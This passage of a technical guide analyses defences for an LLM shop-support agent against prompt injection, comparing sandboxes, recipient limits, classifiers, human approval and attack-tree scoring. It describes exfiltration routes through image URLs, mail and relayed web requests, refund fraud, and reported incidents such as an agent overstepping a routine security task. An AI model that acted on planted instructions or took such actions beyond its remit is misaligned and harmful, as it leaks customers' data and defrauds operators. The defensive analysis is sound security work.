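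Read-only access would mean removing the refund tool and letting the mail tool only save drafts. The assistant could then no longer send data out by mail or issue fraudulent refunds, but staff would have to issue refunds and send replies themselves. Data could still leave through image addresses and web requests. Copilot could not send mail on its own either, as Reddy and Gujral note, but the data still got out.

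### Sandboxing

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system restricts which files a program can use and which servers it can contact. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one for shell commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use, because the agent can act freely within the limits and needs to ask only to go beyond them. The figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

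Agents need limits on both network and file access. Anthropic explains that without network limits, a misled agent could send out any file it can read, and without file limits, it could break out of the sandbox and regain network access. Even a well-built sandbox has gaps. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools and plugin servers run outside it, and Anthropic warns that any permitted connection can still leak data the agent can read. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenClaw's settings also let users turn the sandbox off.

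The shop's assistant has no shell, so a sandbox would do less for it than for a coding agent. If the shop let the web tool connect only to the courier, data could no longer leave through that tool's requests. Data could still leave by mail, because the mail tool needs its connection to the mail server. It could also leave through image requests, because the staff member's browser makes them outside the sandbox.

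An organisation that uses an agent hosted by a provider may not control the agent's network, and so may depend on the provider to limit where the agent can send data. In a 2025 demonstration called ShadowLeak, a planted email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send inbox data to an attacker's address. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might never have appeared in the customer's own monitoring, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out.

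### Limits on recipients, sites and output

The mail tool could be limited to emailing the sender of the open complaint. This stops text planted in a web page, a document or memory from causing records to be sent to a third party, which removes three of the twelve attacks, provided the attacker doesn't also have a complaint open. It can't stop the most obvious attack, in which the attacker writes the complaint and receives the reply.

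Limiting the web tool to approved pages prevents the agent from sending data directly to other sites, but EchoLeak is a reason to check, before approving a page, what it does with the address it receives. If an approved site fetches other addresses on request, the agent can reach the rest of the web through it.

The shop could stop displaying links and images in the chat window. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer rendering links. This is more reliable than Microsoft's filter, which had to recognise every form a link could take. Blocking images stops data from leaking through image addresses, but it also hides the customer's photograph of the cracked kettle. Ordinary software could load such attachments from the shop's own storage and show them separately, without letting the assistant choose any address.

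Together, these three limits block all but one of the twelve attacks. The remaining attack starts in a customer's mail and ends in a reply to that customer. The narrower order search blocks it, at least for records in the database. The support inbox also contains other people's names and addresses, so the mail tool should open only the current complaint.

### Classifiers on proposed actions

An action classifier checks tool calls before they run. Claude Code's auto mode uses one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, low-risk calls, such as reading a file, skip the check, and a separate model evaluates the rest. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or the agent's explanations. Text planted in a tool's output therefore can't directly influence the classifier, and a misled agent's explanations can't affect its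 decision.

The check has two passes. A fast one errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured both on real tool calls by its staff, on real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and on artificial attempts to send data out:

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Exfiltration attempts missed (of 1,000) |
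|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass makes the system bearable to use, but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 overeager actions in the sample, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The rate also depends heavily on the cases tested. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration scenarios, in which the classifier had a miss rate of 81%. The agent made many of the risky changes through file edits that the classifier never examined.

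Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test that dealt directly with prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because without it the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts.

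The same test is more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With that model, a comparable review mode cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and nobody adapted them to either system.

In the shop, a classifier would be given a request to deal with complaint 118, followed by a call that mails another customer's address to a stranger. It would probably block this call, so it makes leaking data by mail or web request harder. Leaks through an image in a chat reply need a separate check because the reply isn't a tool call. The classifier would also miss refund fraud, since a refund fits the staff member's request and a classifier that isn't shown the complaint can't determine whether the kettle is broken.

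### Human approval

A person could see from the photograph that the kettle is fine. Approval can therefore catch some frauds that the other controls miss, but only if the approver pays attention.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides a better measure. The testers did coding work with an agent and approved its actions as they went. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

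Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These results may overstate the problem. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces approval. But even if careful staff caught three times as many dangerous requests as these testers, they would still miss most of them.

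Fewer permission requests should help people review each one carefully. If sandboxing cut requests by 84%, as it did in Anthropic's internal use, someone who now sees 50 would see eight. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans contain more to disagree with, but the gap suggests that people review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

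The shop could therefore allow small refunds under a fixed limit without approval, and require approval only for larger refunds and for replies that contain order details. Any attack that uses an action requiring approval must then also get past the approver, who may still miss some attacks.

The software also has to verify that the approval came from the user. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser agent. Another browser extension could forge a click, and the agent would accept it as the user's. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the agent could read private data without any visible sign.

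### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A team can also decide which capabilities one agent may combine before it chooses any individual controls. Willison's lethal trifecta is a warning against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The remedy is to remove at least one of them. Meta published a broader rule in October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent working unsupervised should have no more than two of these properties:

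- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta's rule calls for human approval or another reliable check. The agent can also start a new session with a fresh context. Different versions of the shop's assistant fare differently under the two rules:

| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What planted text could still cause |
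|---|---|---|---|
| All its present tools | Complete | Needs supervision | Data theft and refund fraud |
| Reads one complaint, issues refunds and replies, with no access to other customers' data | Incomplete | Needs supervision | Refund fraud |
| Reads mail and orders and issues refunds, with every exit closed | Incomplete | Needs supervision | Refund fraud |
| Reads mail and orders and drafts replies as plain text | Incomplete | Allowed | A misleading draft |
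| Has all its tools, but reads only staff requests and checked order fields | Incomplete | Allowed | Nothing, unless staff paste it in |

In the second and third rows, the trifecta misses the refund fraud because it covers only data theft. Meta's rule catches the fraud because it counts the refund tool as a sensitive system and a refund as a change.

Willison raised a similar objection to Meta's rule, arguing that combining untrusted input with the power to change things can cause harm even without private data. Meta replied that the second property covers any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it contains private data. Meta also relabelled the permitted pairs from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply is sound, but it makes the rule depend on each team's judgement of what is sensitive. A shop might leave its mail tool off the list of sensitive systems, for example, if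 it forgot that customers trust emails from its address.

Neither rule covers an agent that causes harm without an attacker. Deng and colleagues describe one such case, in which OpenClaw, asked for a routine security inspection, changed the firewall and stopped services until the system was inaccessible.

Following the rules also means the shop loses much of what it wanted from the assistant. A support assistant has to read strangers' mail, and without the order search or the refund tool it is mostly a drafting aid. Splitting the work into two sessions restores some of the lost functions. One session, like CaMeL's reader, reads outsiders' text and returns only an order number and a yes or no about damage. A fresh session then looks up the order and issues the refund. This works only if software checks the format of what the first session passes on, and if the second session loads no notes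 from memory. A false yes would still get through, so the refund tool needs the same policy as in the CaMeL example.

When the shop can't split a task, Meta's rule requires human approval or another reliable check. Anthropic's experiment is a good reason to doubt human approval. Software could instead enforce the refund policy and return money only to the card used for the purchase. Staff would then review only the exceptions, so a tired approver could do less damage.

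Both rules also depend on an accurate account of what the agent can reach. Cline's bug-sorting agent read strangers' text and ran commands, but its permissions gave it almost no sensitive access apart from a key for its model. A team that checked only those permissions could have concluded that the agent had just two of Meta's three properties, and missed the shared cache that gave it a path to the third.

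## Scoring attack paths and the effect of controls

A cut set shows the shop's team which steps it would have to block, but few controls block a step completely, and the team can't build them all at once. This month it might have time to restrict the mail tool's recipients or to install a detector, but not both. The team can score each path through the attack tree by how likely it is and how much harm it would do, then score it again as if a control were in place. It can then start with the control that lowers the scores most for the effort involved. The ranking depends heavily on what the numbers mean and how the team combines them.

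### Ratings, probabilities and severity scores

The simplest scores are ratings on an ordinal scale, such as low, moderate and high, or 1 to 5. The ratings have an order but no fixed distance between them, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that people multiply such ratings anyway, which can rank risks in the wrong order. In one example, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would probably count as frequent, and the second would rank higher because each spill is larger. But the first leak spills 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

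A team can legitimately multiply probabilities, and can check them against what later happens, but it needs data to estimate them.

Severity scores are the third option. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a software flaw out of 10, based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage could follow. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A severe flaw may be in software that nobody attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within 30 days.

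Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared EPSS and CVSS for a team that can examine only 5% of new flaws. They ranked 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 by the scores available 30 days after publication, then checked which ones a US government catalogue listed as exploited over the next 180 days. The EPSS list included 16 of the 40 exploited flaws and the CVSS list only 5. For flaws from early 2026, the EPSS list included 3 of the 11 exploited flaws and the CVSS list 4, but these numbers are too small to show much. In the 2025 data, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list went to flaws that all scored 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule determined most of the list.

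*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of exploited flaws had an EPSS probability above 50% at any time before their exploitation became known. A forecast of 10% isn't wrong just because the event happens, but a team that waited for a probability above 50% before acting would have missed most of these flaws.

EPSS covers published flaws in software that many organisations use. Nobody has comparable records for the attack paths through one shop's assistant, so the two methods below rely on ordinal ratings and severity scores.

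### How MATRA scores a path

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, describe a method that uses ordinal ratings. An analyst goes through four stages:

1. Draw the data-flow diagram and list the assets.
2. Ask the system's owner how bad it would be if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and rate the impact low, moderate or high.
3. Build an attack tree for each serious outcome. Under the outcome are the objectives, which an attacker must achieve jointly. Under each objective are techniques, and under those are vectors, the specific routes that this system offers.
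4. Rate the likelihood of each vector, combine the ratings and multiply by the impact.

For a vector's likelihood, the analyst makes two judgements. One is how well the attacker's ability fits the skill required. The other is how likely the vector is to succeed against the existing controls. A lookup table combines them:

| Fit between ability and skill | Success unlikely | Success moderately likely | Success highly likely |
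|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Suppose an unskilled stranger wants to get the shop's records out by a route that takes moderate skill. The fit is moderate, so the likelihood is High with no control in place and Low with a control that works well. If the route took little skill, the fit would be high and the same control would lower the likelihood only to Moderate.

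Within an objective, the analyst keeps the highest likelihood, because an attacker will take the easiest route. Across objectives, the analyst keeps the lowest, because the attack fails if any objective does:

likelihood(outcome) = min over objectives of (max over vectors of likelihood)

With low, moderate and high counting as 1, 2 and 3, likelihood times impact gives a risk between 1 and 9.

### Theft of customer data through OpenClaw

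Van hamme and colleagues applied MATRA to a realistic but hypothetical set-up of OpenClaw. A developer who single-handedly runs an online booking service gives the agent instructions through Telegram. The agent also answers customer support mail, runs shell commands and queries the live customer database. The analysis identified nine harmful outcomes, eight of them with High impact.

In the case closest to the shop's, a customer with little technical ability plants instructions in an email to steal other customers' records. The attack has two objectives, to mislead the model and to get the data out, and both have High likelihood by default. The impact is also High because disclosing personal data has legal consequences, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9.

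The developer could run the agent's shell commands in a sandbox with no network connection, so that they couldn't send data out. However, the tool that sends mail runs outside the sandbox. The agent could also put data in an image address in a chat reply, and Telegram would load that address automatically. The easiest exit is therefore still rated High, and the risk score remains 9.

Two more controls bring the score down to 3: a list of permitted mail recipients, and software that removes or rewrites links containing encoded data before a reply reaches the chat. Every exit then has a Low likelihood. The likelihood of misleading the model stays High because the agent is supposed to read support mail, but the lower of the two ratings counts, so the score is 1 × 3 = 3.

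The final score also depends on the sandbox, even though the sandbox alone changed nothing, because without it data could still leave through a shell command. Each of the three controls would seem worthless to a developer who scored them one at a time. Van hamme and colleagues partly address this by recommending a second view, the full attack surface, which includes every feasible vector and would show that the sandbox closes one.

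The Low rating for mail is hard to accept because the list has to allow replies to customers, as in the shop, and the attacker is a customer. Cleaning the chat replies doesn't affect the text of a mail. Unless the developer also limits what a mail reply may contain, the mail exit should stay at High and the risk at 9.

The tree also has no objective for reading the records, so it would not show the effect of limiting each order search to one customer, even though that limit would stop all twelve attacks in the shop's tree. The shop's team could fix this by adding a third objective.

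### Database damage without an attacker

MATRA also covers accidents. In one example, the developer asks OpenClaw to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the payment condition, so it cancels the paid bookings too. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund them, and the revenue report is wrong. A control against planted text would not have helped, because the accident involved no planted text.

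An accident has no attacker whose ability the analyst can rate, so the analyst estimates how often the model would make the mistake. Van hamme and colleagues chose Moderate. The agent has full write access, so the mistake can do damage and the second objective is High. The lower of the two ratings is Moderate, which combined with High impact gives a risk of 6. Read-only access to the database reduces the second objective to Low and the risk to 3.

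| Outcome | Controls | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer steals records | None | High | High | 9 |
| Customer steals records | Sandbox | High | High | 9 |
| Customer steals records | Sandbox, recipient list and cleaned replies | Low | High | 3 |
| Competitor overloads the database | None | High | High | 9 |
| Competitor overloads the database | Limits on queries and connections | Low | High | 3 |
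| Agent corrupts bookings by mistake | None | Moderate | High | 6 |
| Agent corrupts bookings by mistake | Read-only access | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox would not help with either database problem, since the agent has to reach the database to do its work. Read-only access would prevent the agent from doing its task of cancelling bookings. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent, which would still let the agent cancel bookings.

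The risk score of 6 may be too high. The impact ratings for this set-up put accidental damage to the database's integrity at Moderate and deliberate damage at High. MATRA gives each outcome the worst rating across all causes, so accidental damage is also scored as High. With a Moderate rating, its risk would be 2 × 2 = 4, and read-only access would lower it to 2. A team choosing between read-only access and a control against theft should score each cause with its own impact.

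### CVSS scores for a healthcare assistant

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) assign CVSS scores to attack–defence trees for their healthcare assistant. They had already scored the same system with 1–5 ratings in their goal-driven risk assessment, judging likelihood by the technical skill and knowledge of hospital procedures an attacker would need. The CVSS version replaces those judgements with scores for published software flaws that resemble each attack step.

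Each leaf gets an exploitability score from the standard CVSS formula:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the values. The values for privileges apply when the attack stays within one security domain, as Nagaraja and Bahsi assume.

| Factor | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Any network 0.85, neighbouring network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
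| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special preparation | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, ordinary user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether a legitimate user has to do something | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |

An attack that anyone can carry out over the internet, without preparation, an account or help from a user, gets the maximum score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. As in MATRA, an OR node takes the highest score among its children and an AND node takes the lowest. Impact is added only at the root, so a step shared by several goals has the same exploitability in each.

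One path in the tree ends with the assistant giving manipulated medical advice. The attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, in any of five ways, and then injects instructions. The easiest of the five is malware on a user's computer, which has an exploitability score of 3.89. The injection step also scores 3.89, so the path's exploitability is min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89. Under CVSS, a high impact on integrity adds 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, which brings the total to 7.5 out of 10 after rounding up.

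Suppose the hospital ties each session to an approved device. Nagaraja and Bahsi model this by raising the malware route's complexity to high and requiring an ordinary user's privileges, which gives the route a score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62. But the attacker can switch to a hijacked account or be a malicious user, both of which score 2.84. The path's score therefore drops only to 2.84, and the total to 6.5.

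Nagaraja and Bahsi compared this control with three larger sets of defences. They rated costs from 1 (a small configuration change) to 4 (a major programme across the organisation).

| Defences | Easiest way in | Injection step | Whole path | Score out of 10 | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Device check only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Controls on all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
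| Text clean-up, delimiters and prompt rules | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Controls on all ways in, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Inexpensive measures at the injection step lowered the exploitability score more than the single device check did, and human approval did not lower it further once every entry point had a control. In a second path, where the attacker manipulates the software that coordinates the agent's tasks, controls on execution and controls on every precondition each reduced exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62.

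These results are a poor guide to indirect prompt injection. The tree requires an attacker to take over the prompt channel before injecting anything, even when the instructions arrive in a medical knowledge base. A stranger who emails the shop doesn't need to hijack an account or a computer, so that entry step would score 3.89 even if every staff account had a stronger login. Only measures at the injection step would make a difference, and their scores depend on attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Adding delimiters changes it from low to high, which reduces exploitability by 43% regardless of how many attacks the delimiters stop. Adaptive attackers nearly always got past similar markings.

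### Ties at 7.5

Thirteen of the fifteen paths that Nagaraja and Bahsi tabulated score 7.5. They attribute this to choosing attacks that are possible over a network without special access, and giving each goal a high impact in only one respect. CVSS has few possible values, so these choices produce the same total for very different attacks. They want readers to use the scores to compare defences, and the trees to see where each path is weak.

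That fairly describes what the scores can do once a team has picked a path, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which of the thirteen to work on first. Nagaraja and Bahsi also accept that CVSS 3.1, which they used, has no native way to represent problems such as agents that call tools in endless loops. They suggest repeating the work with version 4.0.

The odd constants in the CVSS formula are less of a concern than they look. The specification doesn't explain them, but CVSS's maintainers labelled a set of real flaws by severity and hired mathematicians to fit an equation to the labels. Mell and colleagues later had 12 experts compare 66 common types of flaw. The official scores differed by an average of 0.13 points, and at most 0.40, from the closest set of scores consistent with the experts' views. This supports CVSS as a summary of expert opinion about single flaws, but the experts didn't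 evaluate attack paths or the likelihood of an attack.

### What the minimum and maximum leave out

The rule for combining scores should depend on what the scores measure. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* sets out a general framework for such rules.

| What the team wants to know | Steps that must all succeed | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal likelihood or CVSS exploitability, in the two methods above | Take the lowest | Take the highest |
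| Probability of the likeliest attack | Multiply | Take the highest |
| Probability that at least one attack works | Multiply | 1 minus the product of the chances of failure |
| Attacker's lowest cost | Add | Take the lowest |

The multiplications assume that the steps are independent, and the third row also assumes that the attacker tries every alternative. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) gives a cost example with two attacks, where the steps of one cost 60 + 30 = 90 and the steps of the cheaper one cost 60 + 5 = 65.

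Taking the minimum can lead a team to choose the wrong control. Suppose the shop's assistant follows a planted instruction 20% of the time and, once misled, leaks the records 80% of the time. One control cuts the 80% to 20%, and another cuts the original 20% to 15%.

| Controls | Model follows | Records get out | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Control on exits | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
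| Control on the model | 15% | 80% | 15% | 12% |

Scoring by the minimum credits only the control on the model, even though the control on exits prevents three quarters of the successful attacks. It also misjudges long chains, because five uncertain steps get the same score as one. In *SynChain* (2026), attacks on agents that operate computers succeeded about 98% of the time when they needed no intermediate steps, but the success rate collapsed for chains of more than three links.

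Nagaraja and Bahsi consider it an advantage that extra controls stop improving the score. They argue that the minimum identifies the bottleneck and keeps a team from duplicating protection. This would be right if the bottleneck reliably stopped attacks. If it stops only most of them, a second control can catch some of the rest, which is presumably why they still recommend human approval for high-impact medical actions.

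A better reason to use the minimum is that steps may not be independent. Planted text that is good at misleading the model may also be good at getting past a check on outgoing mail. The probability that two steps both succeed cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one, so the minimum is a safe upper limit when nobody knows how the steps are related.

Taking the maximum over alternatives has the opposite fault, since it gives the lowest value the combined probability could have. With five independent routes that each work 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, but the maximum is 20%. An attacker with a single try would succeed only 20% of the time, but strangers can write to the shop as often as they like. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. They say the full-attack-surface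 view partly addresses this, and leave a formal treatment to future work.

One rule tends to overstate the risk and the other to understate it, so a score that uses both is neither an upper nor a lower bound. But minimum and maximum suit ordinal ratings, because they only require that the ratings can be ranked. They also avoid the problem with shared steps, since counting the same rating twice doesn't change the minimum or the maximum. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that for operations with this property, working up from the leaves gives the right answer even when branches share steps.

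### A majority rule that can lower the score too far

Nagaraja and Bahsi add a rule that the injection step gets low complexity if most of the ways in have low complexity, and high complexity otherwise, including when there is a tie. The idea is that an attacker who had difficulty getting in probably has a less stable position to work from.

Their small example shows the problem. It has two ways in, both with low complexity, and the injection step requires an ordinary user's privileges, so that step scores 2.84. When the defender hardens one way in, the vote on complexity is tied, so the injection step is rated high complexity and its score falls to 1.62. If the untouched way in scores at least 2.84, the score for the whole path also falls from 2.84 to 1.62, even though an attacker can still use that way in exactly as before.

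Adding an entry point can have the same effect. If a system has one easy entry point and the developers add a difficult one, the vote is tied and the system appears safer, although the attacker has gained an option. Nagaraja and Bahsi call their treatment of ties "conservative", but high complexity means lower risk in this formula, so a cautious rule would resolve ties to low complexity.

A team can avoid this by scoring each way in together with the injection step that follows it, and taking the maximum only at the end:

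E(path) = max over ways in of min(E(way in), E(injection after that way in))

In the small example, the path score stays at 2.84 because the control leaves one way in untouched. The correction wouldn't change any path score in the prompt-injection table above, because the majority rule there either has no effect or changes a step that isn't the bottleneck.

### Replacing judgement with red-team data

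Both methods depend on expert judgement. MATRA users must judge how much skill a vector takes and how well a control works, while users of the CVSS version must judge which published flaw resembles a step and which factors a control changes. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that scores not based on a large database of published flaws would be inherently vague. Van hamme and colleagues use deliberately coarse scales and record a rating for every node so that others can check it. They also suggest using data from red teams (people hired to attack a system) and from operating logs.

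Data would matter most for the step where the model follows planted text. In the Gray Swan competition, the worst model's attack success rate was seventeen times the best model's, but a three-level scale might put both in the same class.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to measure this step. The researchers replay an agent's task until planted text first appears in its context, then let the agent continue from that point many times and count how often it complies. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the shop could use it with a hosted model.

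If the shop's assistant complies in 6 of 200 runs, the estimated compliance rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. If it complies in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Runs from one starting point test only one planted text in one situation, so the team would also need many different complaints, including some from people who adapt their attacks to the assistant.

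The team can then measure the next step only in runs where the previous one succeeded. Multiplying these figures is valid even if the steps are related:

P(model follows and records get out) = P(model follows) × P(records get out, given that the model follows)

With only six successful runs, the second figure would be very uncertain. A test program could instead make the tool calls that a misled assistant might make. This would show whether the mail tool blocks mail to an unlisted recipient and whether the chat window still loads outside images. Ordinary software should behave the same way every time, so a few well-chosen tests can be enough.

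Krisper recommends entering such estimates as ranges rather than single values and having a computer draw from them thousands of times. This produces a distribution of possible losses, which the team can compare with the loss the shop would tolerate. The shop would still have to estimate how often strangers will attack and what a leaked customer list would cost, since no red team can measure either.

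A recipient limit needs far less testing than a detector. An afternoon of tests could show which addresses the mail tool accepts. The team would need nearly 800 runs with the detector and as many without it to have an 80% chance of confirming that it cuts the assistant's compliance from 3% to 1%.

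## Why controls have to be combined

A team has to combine controls because no known control completely blocks a required step of an attack on an agent like the shop's without also stopping the agent from doing much of its job. A control that could do this would be enough on its own, since every attack on the shop's customer records needs all of its steps.

### The argument in five premises

1. Planted text does harm only if it reaches the context, the model acts on it, and the assistant has a tool or an exit that can carry out the result.
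2. The shop could close the first step by keeping all outsiders' text away from the assistant, which would then be unable to open a complaint.
3. It could close the last step by removing the tools and showing replies as plain text, which would leave a chatbot that staff paste mail into.
4. No model, marking scheme or detector has closed the middle step against attackers who adapt.
5. Ordinary software can close particular tools and exits, but a support assistant has to keep some of them, because it answers the people who write in and sometimes pays them.

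The second and third premises are false for some agents, depending on the agent's job. If an assistant only picks one of twenty fixed help pages, that restriction is enough on its own, because planted text can at worst get somebody the wrong page.

The fourth premise is an empirical finding, so it could go out of date. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews defences ranging from instruction hierarchies to separate contexts for outside data, and finds partial reductions in risk but no general solution. It describes separate contexts as effective, though they make it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources.

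Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks but says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A reader objected in the comments that the paper cited for that claim is about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. This is a fair objection to the word "impossible", but the argument for combining controls depends only on the weaker premise that current models don't reliably keep the two apart.

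### Which steps each control closes

We can use the shop's attack tree to check the fifth premise. Suppose the order search already leaves out the delivery note, so the tree has four ways in, three exits and twelve attacks. In the table, "closed" means software makes the step impossible, "less" means the control makes the step less likely to work, and a dash means the control doesn't affect the step. "Limited" means software closes the step except for the customer whose complaint is open.

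| Control | Mail in | Page in | Document in | Note in | Model follows | Order search | Mail out | Image out | Web out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden text | less | less | less | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Staff review of new documents | – | – | less | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Only fixed fields in memory | – | – | – | closed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Robust model with a detector | – | – | – | – | less | – | – | – | – |
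| Order search for one customer | – | – | – | – | – | limited | – | – | – |
| Replies only to the complaint's sender | – | – | – | – | – | – | limited | – | – |
| No outside images in the chat window | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | closed | – |
| Tracking pages only | – | less | – | – | – | – | – | – | closed |
| Classifier on tool calls | – | – | – | – | – | – | less | – | less |
| Staff approval of outgoing mail | – | – | – | – | – | – | less | – | – |

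No control fully blocks a step that all twelve attacks share. The best rating any control gets in the columns for incoming mail and the model is "less", so the shop can be sure of stopping an emailed attack only at the order search or the exits.

The narrow order search stops every attack on other customers' records, but it still has to return the record of the customer whose complaint is open. Planted text in a supplier's manual could make the assistant put that customer's name and address in an image URL, which would send them to the supplier. This could happen whenever a search brought up the manual, letting the supplier collect the customer list one record at a time.

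The recipient limit has the opposite gap, because the stranger who writes a complaint also receives the reply. With both limits in place, the most the assistant can do by mail is send customers their own records. The two limits are worth combining because each covers the gap in the other.

### A set for the shop

Five limits in ordinary software cover all twelve attacks and the refund tool, which has a tree of its own:

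- The order search and the inbox return only data about the customer whose complaint is open.
- The mail tool replies only to the sender of that complaint.
- The chat window shows no outside images or links.
- The web tool opens only the courier's tracking pages, at an address that software builds from the parcel number.
- The refund tool pays only the card used for the purchase, never pays more than the price, and waits for a member of staff above a fixed amount.

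The shop should still choose a robust model and run a detector, because none of the five limits would stop planted text from putting a promise of free repairs for life into a reply, or from helping a dishonest customer get £40 back for a working kettle.

The limits could also contain mistakes. EchoLeak got its data out through an approved site that relayed it. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, describes two further problems. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the agent needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. The shop should therefore keep its five limits in settings that the assistant can't edit.

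*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar division of labour among four layers of controls in a healthcare system. The labels and prompt rules are the most brittle layer, because they depend on the model following instructions about how to read its input. The other three layers can still contain the damage when the agent obeys planted text. They are a sandbox, a proxy that keeps raw credentials away from the agent, and limits on network destinations.

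The five limits remove some of the assistant's useful functions. It can no longer apologise to everyone whose parcel is late, write to a manufacturer or look up a recall notice. Customers' photographs appear in the chat window only if other software loads them, and a customer whose card has been cancelled has to wait for staff. The assistant can still handle an ordinary complaint, like the one about the cracked kettle, from start to finish.

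A ready-made list would have fitted less well. Chu proposes a minimal set for agents in production:

- a safety-trained model with filtered tool output
- access control and provenance for memory
- sandboxed tools and authenticated tool servers
- signed messages between agents, with monitoring of their behaviour
- full logging, with human review of irreversible actions

The shop has one agent and no shell, so signed messages and sandboxing would do little for it. Nothing on the list stops the staff member's browser from loading an image from a stranger's server. The list does include logging, which the shop still lacks. The shop would never find that gap from its attack tree, because logging doesn't block any of the attack steps at the tree's leaves.

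### When two layers miss the same attacks

Suppose the shop's detector misses 5% of attacks and a classifier on tool calls misses 4%. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the detector missed)

If a detector misses 5% of attacks, a classifier misses 4%, and the two fail independently, then 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of attacks get past both, or 2 in 1,000. But the detector might also miss every attack that the classifier misses. The classifier then misses 0.04 / 0.05 = 80% of the attacks that get past the detector, and the detector adds nothing to the classifier. In total, 4% of attacks get through, or 40 in 1,000. The two miss rates are the same in both cases, so a team can't tell from them whether 2 or 40 attacks in 1,000 will get through.

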